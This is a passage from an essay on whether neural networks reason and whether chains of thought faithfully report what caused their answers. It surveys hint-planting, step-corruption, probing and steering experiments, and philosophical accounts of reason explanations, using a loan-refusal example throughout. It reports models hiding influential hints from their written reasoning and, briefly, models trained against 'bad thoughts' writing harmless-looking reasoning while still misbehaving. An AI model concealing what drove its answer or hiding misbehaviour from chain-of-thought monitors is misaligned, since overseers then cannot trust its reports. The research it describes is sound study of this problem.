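To find out how, the researchers made a copy of each program that differed only in the digit at the end of the chain, such as 3 in place of 8. They ran the model on both, then replaced the internal values at a single place in the original's run with those from the copy's run. If the model then answered 3, that place had been carrying the digit. In many programs the digit moved along the chain, from the 8 to the "b" in the next assignment, then to the "q", and finally to the question. One attention head, a component that moves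 information between positions in the text, took part in the second and third steps. Millière, who also worked on the experiment, and Buckner call this a clear case of non-content-specific computation, because it works for any letters and digits. They leave open whether it is a bare inferential transition, which depends on whether the representations are sentence-like enough and the procedure robust enough.

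The model still had its old shortcut. When a chain had several steps and its digit stood on the first line, the model's first layer passed the digit straight to the end of the program. The tracking mechanism overrode this guess when necessary. So the model could reach one correct answer by following the chain and another largely because of where the digit stood, and a score of 99.9% would not distinguish them. The tracing was also incomplete, since the researchers lost the signal partway through four-step chains.

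This model learned nothing except these programs. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a version of GPT-2, which had learned from ordinary text. They gave it "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for the two possible next letters,

$$\delta = \text{logit}(C) - \text{logit}(B),$$

where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The model gets the syllogism right if $\delta$ is positive.

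Early layers favoured B, because B had followed "All A are" in the first premise. Other components then detected that B occurred in both premises, and one attention head lowered B's score, which left C ahead. Performance fell when the researchers disabled the components involved by replacing their outputs with averages, but held up when they disabled all the other attention heads instead. The same circuit was necessary and sufficient for every valid form of syllogism on which the model reached at least 60% accuracy.

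When the arguments used real words instead of letters, other attention heads brought in what the model had learned about the world. This knowledge can override the circuit when a valid argument has an unbelievable premise, such as that all people are blond. People similarly accept more invalid syllogisms when the conclusion is believable, so such interference does not show that a system never reasons.

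A better reason for caution is that the circuit may go wrong even when nothing interferes with it. If it only suppresses the repeated term, it will also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow. It would then resemble Turri's Mr Lacy, who reached a correct conclusion by a rule that also permits bad ones. Kim and colleagues deny that the mechanism involves abstract logical principles. They found similar suppression in models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with a more complicated division of labour in the larger ones.

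*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues more generally for scepticism. It describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns probabilities to the next token given the current context, and argues that the model's apparent logic consists of statistical regularities that training never guarantees. Training does indeed give no guarantee, but a machine that applied modus ponens without error could also be a Markov kernel, so the description doesn't tell us whether there is a logical mechanism inside.

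Højer's proposed measures are more useful. If $y$ follows from $x$ by a rule, a model that respects the rule should satisfy $\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta_r$ for some small $\delta_r$. Changes that preserve the logic should also hardly affect its predictions. If a model gives the right next step a probability of 0.9, but only 0.6 when two premises swap places, its prediction depends on something other than the logic.

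### The loan and the proof

Suppose a language model writes a short proof that the square of an even number is even. Let $n$ be even, so that $n = 2k$ for some whole number $k$. Then $n^2 = 4k^2 = 2(2k^2)$, so $n^2$ is even. The proof's validity depends only on how its lines relate to each other. Sylvan, following Gilbert Harman, distinguishes arguments from the activity of inferring, and a model could recite a valid argument without inferring its conclusion. The table shows what each account would require of the proof-writing model and of the income network.

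| Account | The refusal rests on the unstable income if | The theorem rests on the earlier lines if | Does it require beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | the income produces or sustains the refusal by a normal route | the lines produce the theorem by a normal route | as usually stated |
| Counterfactual | the income does this, or would have without the actual cause | the lines do this, or would have | as usually stated |
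| Doxastic | the network believes that the income is a good reason to refuse | the model believes that the lines support the theorem | yes |
| Taking condition | the network takes the income to support refusal, and refuses because of this | the model takes the lines to support the theorem, and concludes it because of this | yes, or similar states of a thinker |
| Shea's general procedures | a general procedure applies a lending rule to the income | the procedure would work for other subjects | no |
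| Bare inferential transitions | the procedure is also logical and works on sentence-like representations | the same | no |
| Buckner's lower bound | the network generalises to new applicants by features that matter for repayment | the model adapts its method to new problems with a similar structure | no |

A simple experiment is to change "even" to "a multiple of 3" in the proof. A model that had only memorised the text might still write $4k^2$, while one that used the premise should write $n = 3k$ and $n^2 = 9k^2 = 3(3k^2)$. This variant is also common in textbooks, so researchers should try unfamiliar ones, such as a newly invented operation with stated properties. Success would be evidence that the model meets Buckner's standard and, if it extended across subjects, that the model uses a general procedure. To show a bare inferential transition, researchers would also have to look inside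 the model, as Wu and colleagues did, and find parts that play the same role in different sentences.

The income network could pass a causal test and still be relying on a content-specific association between irregular earnings and refusal. The engineer could test for a more general procedure by giving it an unfamiliar lending rule, such as refusing anyone who has changed jobs three times in a year, and seeing whether it applies the rule correctly. But an experienced loan officer may also go straight from irregular earnings to a refusal. Even the inference from "the roses are red" to "the roses are coloured", which Valaris discusses, depends on what the words mean and not on logical form. If only general procedures counted as reasoning, many ordinary human inferences would not count either, which favours Buckner's more permissive standard for cases like the loan.

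Another experiment comes closer to testing the idea behind the taking condition. The engineer leaves the unstable income in the file and adds that a wealthy guarantor will cover any missed payment. The income is still unstable, but it is now much weaker evidence about whether the bank will be repaid. A loan officer who had refused because of the income should reconsider. If the network's probability of refusing stays the same, the income probably affects it as fun affects the depressive. If the probability falls, the network responds to whether the income supports refusal as well as to the income itself. It could do this without representing the relation of support, as the toddler perhaps does, so the result would not establish that the taking condition holds.

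If networks have no beliefs, no experiment of this kind could show that they satisfy the accounts that require beliefs. The causal and counterfactual theories can be adapted naturally, since we can ask whether one internal representation produces another without deciding whether either is a belief. The doxastic theory and the taking condition are harder to adapt, because the extra state they require is itself a view about what supports what. Millière and Buckner treat the question of whether language models have beliefs as controversial. They report four conditions proposed by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein: a belief-like state should track the truth, cohere with other such states, be detectable by the same method across subjects, and guide what the model outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein trained classifiers to read such states from a model's internal activity, but the classifiers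 did worse than chance when the statements were negated, so they had probably learned to detect something other than belief.

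## Tests of whether the stated reason produced the answer

The comparison between the postcode network and the income network depended on the engineer knowing what had produced each refusal. She found out by changing the postcode and the earnings, which she already suspected. A real application contains hundreds of details, and a language model may also respond to the order of the documents or to a phrase in its instructions. Researchers can't vary everything, so they add an influence they can track, damage the written rationale, or examine the network's internal activity.

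### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what produced the prediction. Faithfulness is independent of plausibility. If the postcode led to the refusal, "the applicant's income is unstable" is plausible but unfaithful, whereas "the applicant lives in the wrong district" would be faithful but would convince nobody that the refusal was right. Someone who only reads a rationale can judge only its plausibility, and the choice-blindness experiments showed how convincing a false account can be. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applies the same distinction to chains of thought, comparing how important each step appears to a judge with how important it actually is.

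*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides faithfulness into four requirements. The written steps must be causally relevant, and the conclusion must depend on them. The account must be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause of the conclusion. It must also be sound, which most naturally means that it contains no fabrications.

These two faults have different consequences. When a refusal letter cites only income, the applicant may respond by finding a salaried job. This removes one of two obstacles if income and postcode both contributed to the refusal, but none if income contributed nothing. Many published "faithfulness" scores measure only one of the four requirements, so a model can score well on one test and badly on another.

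### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think". They found that features such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought (CoT). *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes their result as refuting the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. That picture corresponds to the rationale-alone order, which an ordinary language model need not follow because it can still read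 the question when it answers.

Turpin's models had no special training to reason at length. In "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested two models that had, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The models' written reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, but the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

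Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights. He used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

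These percentages depend heavily on how the chains are scored. Young also used a second procedure, which searched each chain for telltale phrases, then passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three judge models. This procedure gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The table shows the rates from both procedures for the five kinds of hint that added text to the question.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
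|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor example shows why the scores diverge. The phrase search counted any chain that referred to the professor's opinion, whereas the judge had to decide whether the chain depended on that opinion to reach its answer. If a chain mentions the professor, says it will check independently and then gives the professor's answer, it would pass the search, but the judge could reasonably reject it. The models' ranking also depends on the scorer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh by the judge, at 68.3%.

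Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints at a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% Anthropic found. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Young also describes tests by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

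A reasoning model also produces two texts, the chain of thought and the answer that the user sees. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), analyzes 10,506 cases in which the same models had given the hinted answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 visible answers contained such a word.

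The word lists were crude because they missed paraphrases and included words, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", that often occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. It resembles the difference between a loan officer's working notes and her letter to the applicant, who usually receives only the letter.

A model that fails the hint test has omitted a cause of its answer, though the rest of its rationale may be accurate. Passing shows only that the model disclosed one influence, which researchers chose and often made conspicuous, such as a sentence about a stolen answer key on an exam paper. The same model could mention every planted hint and still not mention that a postcode, an ordinary part of a loan application, affected its decision about the loan.

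### Removing and corrupting steps

The hint test shows whether a chain of thought leaves something out. Researchers test whether the chain affects the answer by damaging it and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports such tests on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight multiple-choice tasks. One question states that 30% of an invented people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's working. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

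Lanham and colleagues found that cutting a model's written reasoning short changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit did not seem to come from information hidden in the wording. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. The researchers presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and did not claim that passing them all would prove the reasoning faithful.

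*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning, which can be tested by removing the chain of thought, from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next, which can be tested by corrupting the chain. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that models can answer without their reasoning and still follow it when it is wrong. They tested five models on four yes-or-no tasks. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the task of spotting anachronisms, a misleading chain changed more than half of every model's answers.

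Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, match a change to each of three faults. If the answer was settled before the reasoning, removing the chain should make little difference. If the chain carries information in a code, paraphrasing it should do damage. If the model computes the answer internally while writing filler, a chain about an unrelated problem should serve as well as the original. They score each change on a scale based on logarithms. Where $p$ is the probability of the answer after the original chain and $p'$ its probability without the chain, the score for necessity is

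$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}.$$

The score is zero if removing the chain makes no difference, and approaches 1 as $p'$, the probability without the chain, approaches zero. A higher score doesn't always mean a larger effect on decisions. If removing the chain lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.99 to 0.95, the score is 0.67, even though the change would hardly ever alter a decision. If it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30, the score is only 0.40. Liu's group compares each score with a baseline from the same model, which avoids reading too much into a single number. They also trained copies of one model to have each fault, and report that they could tell the copies apart using the three scores.

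### Necessary and dispensable steps

A chain of reasoning may matter as a whole even if most of its steps do not. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual sentences, or steps, in the reasoning of 16 models. They call a step necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that step alone. The table shows some of their results for school mathematics and for judging whether film reviews are positive.

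| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Mathematics: necessary | Mathematics: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% | 11.1% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
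| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes written steps matter, because OpenAI's o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models had that training. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that single steps are often necessary in some models with that training. Nemotron-Ultra, which they class as lacking that training, reached 88.7% on mathematics. They also class Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking it, although xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model. They inferred the training from the model's behaviour, so Grok-4 cannot be evidence about what the training does.

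Low necessity does not by itself show that steps are decorative. GPT-5.4 wrote several steps about a review that called a film "very, very slow", all pointing to the same verdict. Removing one left the others in place, just as a bank with two sufficient grounds for refusing a loan would still refuse it if one were corrected. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the mathematics problems, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% without written steps and 96% with them, though almost no single step was necessary.

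The very high figures for o4-mini on film reviews also look odd. The task has only two labels, so a model that guessed would recover its original answer about half the time after seeing one step, but o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time. Shuffling its steps changed the answer in 91% of cases, though the order of remarks about a film should hardly affect whether the review is positive. Perhaps the altered text often led to no usable label, which would count as a change of answer. The figures show that o4-mini is sensitive to disruption, but they are weaker evidence that it uses the meaning of each step.

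A more precise test is whether the answer changes to the one predicted. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models lists of facts about invented entities and questions that took two to six lookups to answer. Like Wu and colleagues, they replaced some of a model's internal values (its *activations*) with those from a parallel run. They did this at the words of a single reasoning step, which named a different entity in the parallel run, and left the visible text unchanged. They counted a success only if the final answer changed to the one implied by the substituted entity.

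Inserting activations into Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of trials, compared with 11.3% when the researchers inserted the same activations at a random place. Editing the written step changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of trials. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the original steps contributed. They may be partly right, but some of the gap between the two methods may come from the limits of insertion, since inserting activations at the relevant fact in the question succeeded only 83% of the time, even though the answer depends on that fact. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, success fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones.

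A step's position in the chain may also matter. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions to find where their influence peaks. Basu and Chakraborty describe its result as a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain, after which steps have no causal influence on the answer.

### Invalid reasoning that still helps

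If writing out steps makes a model more accurate, it is tempting to infer that the steps contain good reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a group that includes Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, tested this inference on mazes. The standard search algorithm A* decides which cell to explore next by calculating

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ estimates the distance from $n$ to the goal. A record of the search lists every cell the algorithm considers and every cell it finishes with. A program can check such a record line by line, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary prose.

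The researchers trained small language models from scratch to write a search record and then a path through a maze. These models did much better than one trained to output only paths, but they often wrote an invalid record followed by a correct path. The researchers then trained models on records from other, unrelated mazes. These models performed about as well as those trained on the right records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate but did not consistently make the records more valid.

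*Position* (2025) discusses these experiments and suggests that the training text may help because it has a consistent pattern, not because of its meaning. Lanham and colleagues found no improvement when they replaced a chain with rows of dots, which seems to conflict with this, but their model had never learned to use dots. Liu's group cites earlier work in which models trained on meaningless dots kept their performance.

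Small models that write only about mazes are very different from a model that writes English, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results show that in some tasks the content of a step does determine the answer. The maze experiments still undermine the argument that an improvement in accuracy shows the text before the answer was valid, or at least relevant.

### Reading the answer in advance

Damaging a chain of thought shows what the model would have answered with different text. Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it has written anything. To do this, they train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something about the model's output from its activations.

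Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning began. For each layer, they averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

They then scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed in the direction $w$. They measured success by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

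The AUC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a statement about sport was plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B, for example, improved from 65.4% to 89.6%. This fits the idea that models work out easy answers before they start writing and hard ones as they write.

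A probe may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has decided on it. If the question makes the correct answer fairly obvious, the model's activations may contain enough information for this prediction, even though the model goes on to reach the answer by reasoning. Similarly, a teacher may know which sums a pupil will get right before the pupil has done them.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) reduce this problem by planting hints and recording what the model would have answered without them. They call a response *motivated* if the hint changed the answer to the suggested option, *aligned* if the model would have chosen that option anyway, and *resistant* if the model kept its original answer. They trained probes on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using four sets of questions and only chains of thought that did not mention the hint.

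Before the model wrote anything, the probes distinguished motivated responses from the rest with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. They distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole chain. Probes applied at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano. The early probes are far from reliable, but they show that some signs of a rationalisation are present before the model starts writing it.

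In one experiment with Qwen, a probe could also identify the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the chain of thought. Its accuracy fell nearly to chance in the middle and recovered to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could often identify the hint even when the model had not followed it, so finding the hint in the activations does not show that it influenced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes detect have any causal effect.

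Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured how far a chain of thought engages the same internal concepts as a direct answer to the question. Similarly, high overlap did not reliably indicate that the shared concepts caused the answer. To test whether they did, the researchers had to remove those concepts and measure how far the answer's probability fell.

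### Steering the activations

Cox and colleagues looked for causation by pushing the model's activations towards the opposite answer. At every token after the question, they replaced the activations $x$ at one layer with

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$. Pushing along $w$ changed more answers in every case, and the difference was largest in the biggest models.

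Steering also changed the chains of thought. Asked whether a statement about Lionel Messi and basketball was plausible, the model originally gave a true premise and the right answer. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the statement was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, because the model supports the new answer with a false premise. In other cases, which they call *non-entailment*, the premises remained true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

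Cox and colleagues argue that the answer can bypass the written reasoning, because in some cases the steered model's reasoning does not entail its answer. If steering worked only by altering the text, the altered text should support the altered answer. But they also steered the model while it was writing the final answer, so they might have pushed it directly towards "yes". In cases of confabulation, the false premise in the reasoning could have produced the answer, so the answer may have depended on the text. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether they edited a commitment made before the reasoning, and they propose stopping the intervention before the final answer to find out.

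The experiment still shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence both the reasons and the answer. This result may not apply to newer systems. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, probes predicted answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them.

### Unfaithful but informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, replied to the hint studies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that a chain of thought is better regarded as a scratchpad than as a narrative. There is little reason to expect the chain to mention a hint so simple that the model can use it without writing anything. But if the model needs the scratchpad to work out what the hint means, traces of that work should appear there.

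METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they could not solve on their own, along with clues of varying difficulty. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR counted a chain of thought as faithful, in a relaxed sense, if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In an example METR invented, the model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then completes the calculation in the clue. The dream is made up, but a reader can still follow the calculation.

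Among 21,272 responses in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. METR also gave another model, o3, the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that had relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It was almost as accurate when the clue was trivial.

These results are good evidence that complicated reasoning is hard to keep out of a chain of thought, at least in those models. METR had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models follow clues reliably, and that prompt may also have led them to mention clues more often. More importantly for the loan case, a model that uses a clue to solve a hard mathematics problem leaves a conspicuous gap, because it reaches the right number without a derivation that supports it. A refusal influenced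 by a postcode may leave no gap, because the file already contains an unstable income that seems to justify it. A learned association between a postcode and a refusal is also simple enough for the model to use without a scratchpad.

How developers train models also affects whether chains of thought remain informative. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which penalising models for "bad thoughts" led them to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

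### What causal dependence leaves open

Suppose the tests that damage the reasoning of the bank's new model show that changing the meaning of "the income is unstable" affects the refusal, but rewording it does not. The engineer can conclude that the refusal causally depends on the text, and probably on its content. The applicant then has a reason to dispute that sentence, since correcting it could change the outcome.

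She cannot conclude that the rationale is complete, because the postcode may still have led the model to write the sentence. To find out, she would have to vary the file as well.

A rationale can be true even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. If the income record leads directly to a refusal and the model afterwards writes "because the income is unstable", deleting that explanation doesn't change the refusal, but the explanation is still true. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful. Tests that damage the text measure its effect on the answer, not whether it accurately describes what happened elsewhere in the network.

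Even a complete and accurate account of the causes would not show that any of them worked as a reason. "The income is unstable" might lead to "refuse" just as "I am having so much fun" leads Boghossian's depressive to think of suffering. What a thought triggers can depend on its content even when the connection is not an inference. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane come closer than most to ruling this out, because their test required the new answer to be the one the substituted step implied. But their problems had a definite rule for getting from each step to the next. An unstable income supports refusing a loan only to some degree, and only if nothing else in the file outweighs it. The engineer would therefore also have to find out whether the sentence loses its effect when a wealthy guarantor makes the applicant's income irrelevant.

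## Whether a network's causes can count as its reasons

Suppose the engineer has confirmed that the income network's refusals depend on earnings and not on the postcode. The explanation "because the applicant's income is unstable" then gives the right cause. But a *reason explanation* must cite the decision-maker's own motivating reasons. The unstable income might be only a cause of the refusal, as rust is of a bridge's collapse, or it might be the network's reason for the refusal, as the evidence is Miss Knowit's reason for her verdict.

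### Treating a network as a rational agent

Daniel Dennett argued that explanations by beliefs and desires work for some machines as well as for people. We could predict a chess computer's next move from the flow of electrons in its circuits (the *physical stance*) or from how its program works (the *design stance*). It is much easier to take the *intentional stance* and treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win. We then rank the legal moves from wise to foolish and expect one of the best few. Dennett calls anything we can usefully and extensively predict this way an intentional system.

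In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) applies this to networks trained on labelled examples. He argues that we can often judge whether a decision was justified from an explanation that cites something like beliefs and goals and lets us predict what the system will do with other inputs. We accept such explanations from parole boards and loan officers, whose brains are at least as inscrutable as networks, so he thinks we should normally accept them for machines that do the same jobs. They are also useful because they are short enough to understand and we can check them against later decisions.

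One of Zerilli's examples is a network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and estimates the risk of reoffending. He treats these facts as beliefs fed into the network, and the generalisations it learned in training as built-in beliefs. For example, the network might class offenders as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. From a few such rules, anyone can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of 7 will count as low-risk. The network's goal is to assign risk scores, which Zerilli admits is rather trivial. He claims only that something plays the role of beliefs when we interpret networks, not that they literally have beliefs.

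An explanation of this kind can also expose a bad decision. Researchers found that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. Zerilli interprets the network as believing that snow indicates a wolf. Once we know this, we can dismiss the classification as unjustified, since snow is not a property of wolves.

By Zerilli's standard, the income network's stated reason passes, but the postcode network's fails because it wrongly predicts that the applicant would have got a loan with a steady income. However, "this network refuses files with irregular earnings" predicts the same decisions as the income network's stated reason, without mentioning beliefs or goals. Zerilli accepts that an explanation without them may do just as well if it is brief and accurate. Given that concession, success in predicting ordinary cases gives us no ground for calling the cause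 a reason.

The intentional stance, which treats the network as an agent that wants the loan repaid, and a bare rule about earnings make different predictions about unusual cases. If a wealthy guarantor backs the applicant, an agent that wants repayment should lend, but the rule implies another refusal. If the network lends, and also adjusts sensibly to insurance or a large deposit, the intentional stance predicts decisions that the rule does not, but if the network keeps refusing, the stance misleads us.

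*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that AI decisions are more opaque than human ones. A loan officer's colleagues object if she applies a reason selectively, for example, so her stated reasons help make her predictable.

Zerilli himself describes cases in which knowing the system's "belief" is not enough. One system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor can't tell whether to rely on this association unless she knows where it came from.

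### What a responsible person needs to know

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start with the responsibility of a person who has to act on a system's advice. They hold that we are responsible for an action only under descriptions we are in a position to know. Suppose Herbert, a personnel manager, follows the advice of an accredited system and rejects April, a Black applicant. If the system has a hidden bias, Herbert knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.

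Herbert's position is worse when he and the system disagree. He has read the ten best applications and placed April in the top three because of her work experience, Yale grades, foreign language skills and time working abroad. The system leaves her out of the top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert thinks his reasons are good but not conclusive, and without an explanation he can't tell whether he or the system is mistaken. His choice is therefore arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. Baum and colleagues answer the objection that such disagreements are rare by arguing that a system that only ever confirmed Herbert's judgement would be pointless.

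To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the system relied on and what role each one played. In another version of the case, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, and also as a separate reason against April. Herbert, who has low morals, agrees that the degree no longer counts but thinks a rich and well-connected family is a point in her favour. If he learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he still can't tell whether the bribe cancelled a reason for hiring her, gave a reason against it, or did both.

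This is a good argument that a list of influential factors, or a single counterfactual, can be insufficient. It is less clear that Herbert needs the *system's reasons*. Suppose he reads that a Yale degree adds ten points to an applicant's score, and that a bribe cancels those ten and subtracts five more. That describes causes and how they interact, and it would let him compare the system's assessment with his own. Baum and colleagues allow that other kinds of explanation could work if people interpret them properly, though they think reason explanations suit the task best.

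They also use "motivating reason" in a thin sense, for information that plays a certain role in determining the system's output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. The income network has motivating reasons in this sense, but Quinn's man with the radios seems to have them too, since the information that a radio is off determines what he does.

### Graff's dilemma

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both arguments. Graff argues that neither of the two main families of theories about reason explanations fits opaque models or the methods researchers use to explain them.

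One family of accounts, related to causal theories of basing, identifies an agent's motivating reasons through the agent's causal or dispositional states. These states must ground a normative attitude, roughly that of regarding a consideration as favouring the decision. Graff finds it unclear how an opaque network's states could do this.

That is a demand for an account, and it doesn't show that no account is possible. Sylvan's example of a cat that treats a mouse as prey without having the concept of prey suggests one. Perhaps a network treats income as a reason if it gives income more weight when other facts make it more relevant to repayment, and less weight when they make it less relevant. One such adjustment would prove little, because a programmer could write a spreadsheet formula that adds ten points for a Yale degree unless there was a bribe, and nobody would credit the spreadsheet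 with an attitude. But the comparison becomes weaker as a network handles more kinds of complicating facts, especially ones nobody anticipated. Someone who thinks a normative attitude requires consciousness, or an explicit belief about what favours what, would still not accept that the network has one.

The other family of theories is interpretative, and holds that a reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision seemed good. If someone asks why the loan officer cared about the applicant's earnings, we can answer that she wanted the bank to get its money back. Such answers presuppose that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and Graff argues that opaque models don't meet this condition.

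The wolf classifier gives some reason to doubt that claim. Snow was a good guide to the labels on its training images, so calling a snowy picture "wolf" makes some sense if the aim is to reproduce the labels. But we can explain why the labels matter only by talking about the people who built the classifier. Zerilli could reply that a system has a goal whenever attributing that goal to it helps us predict what it does. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as having a concern. Many classifiers have simple concerns if usefulness for prediction is enough, but "assign a risk score" hardly qualifies if a concern has to make further sense of the decision-maker's outlook.

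Graff proposes treating these explanations as causal, and warns that talk of reasons could create false expectations and make people rely on systems too much. Herbert might well assume that a system with a reason for its advice would notice if the reason stopped applying.

### Models that state considerations themselves

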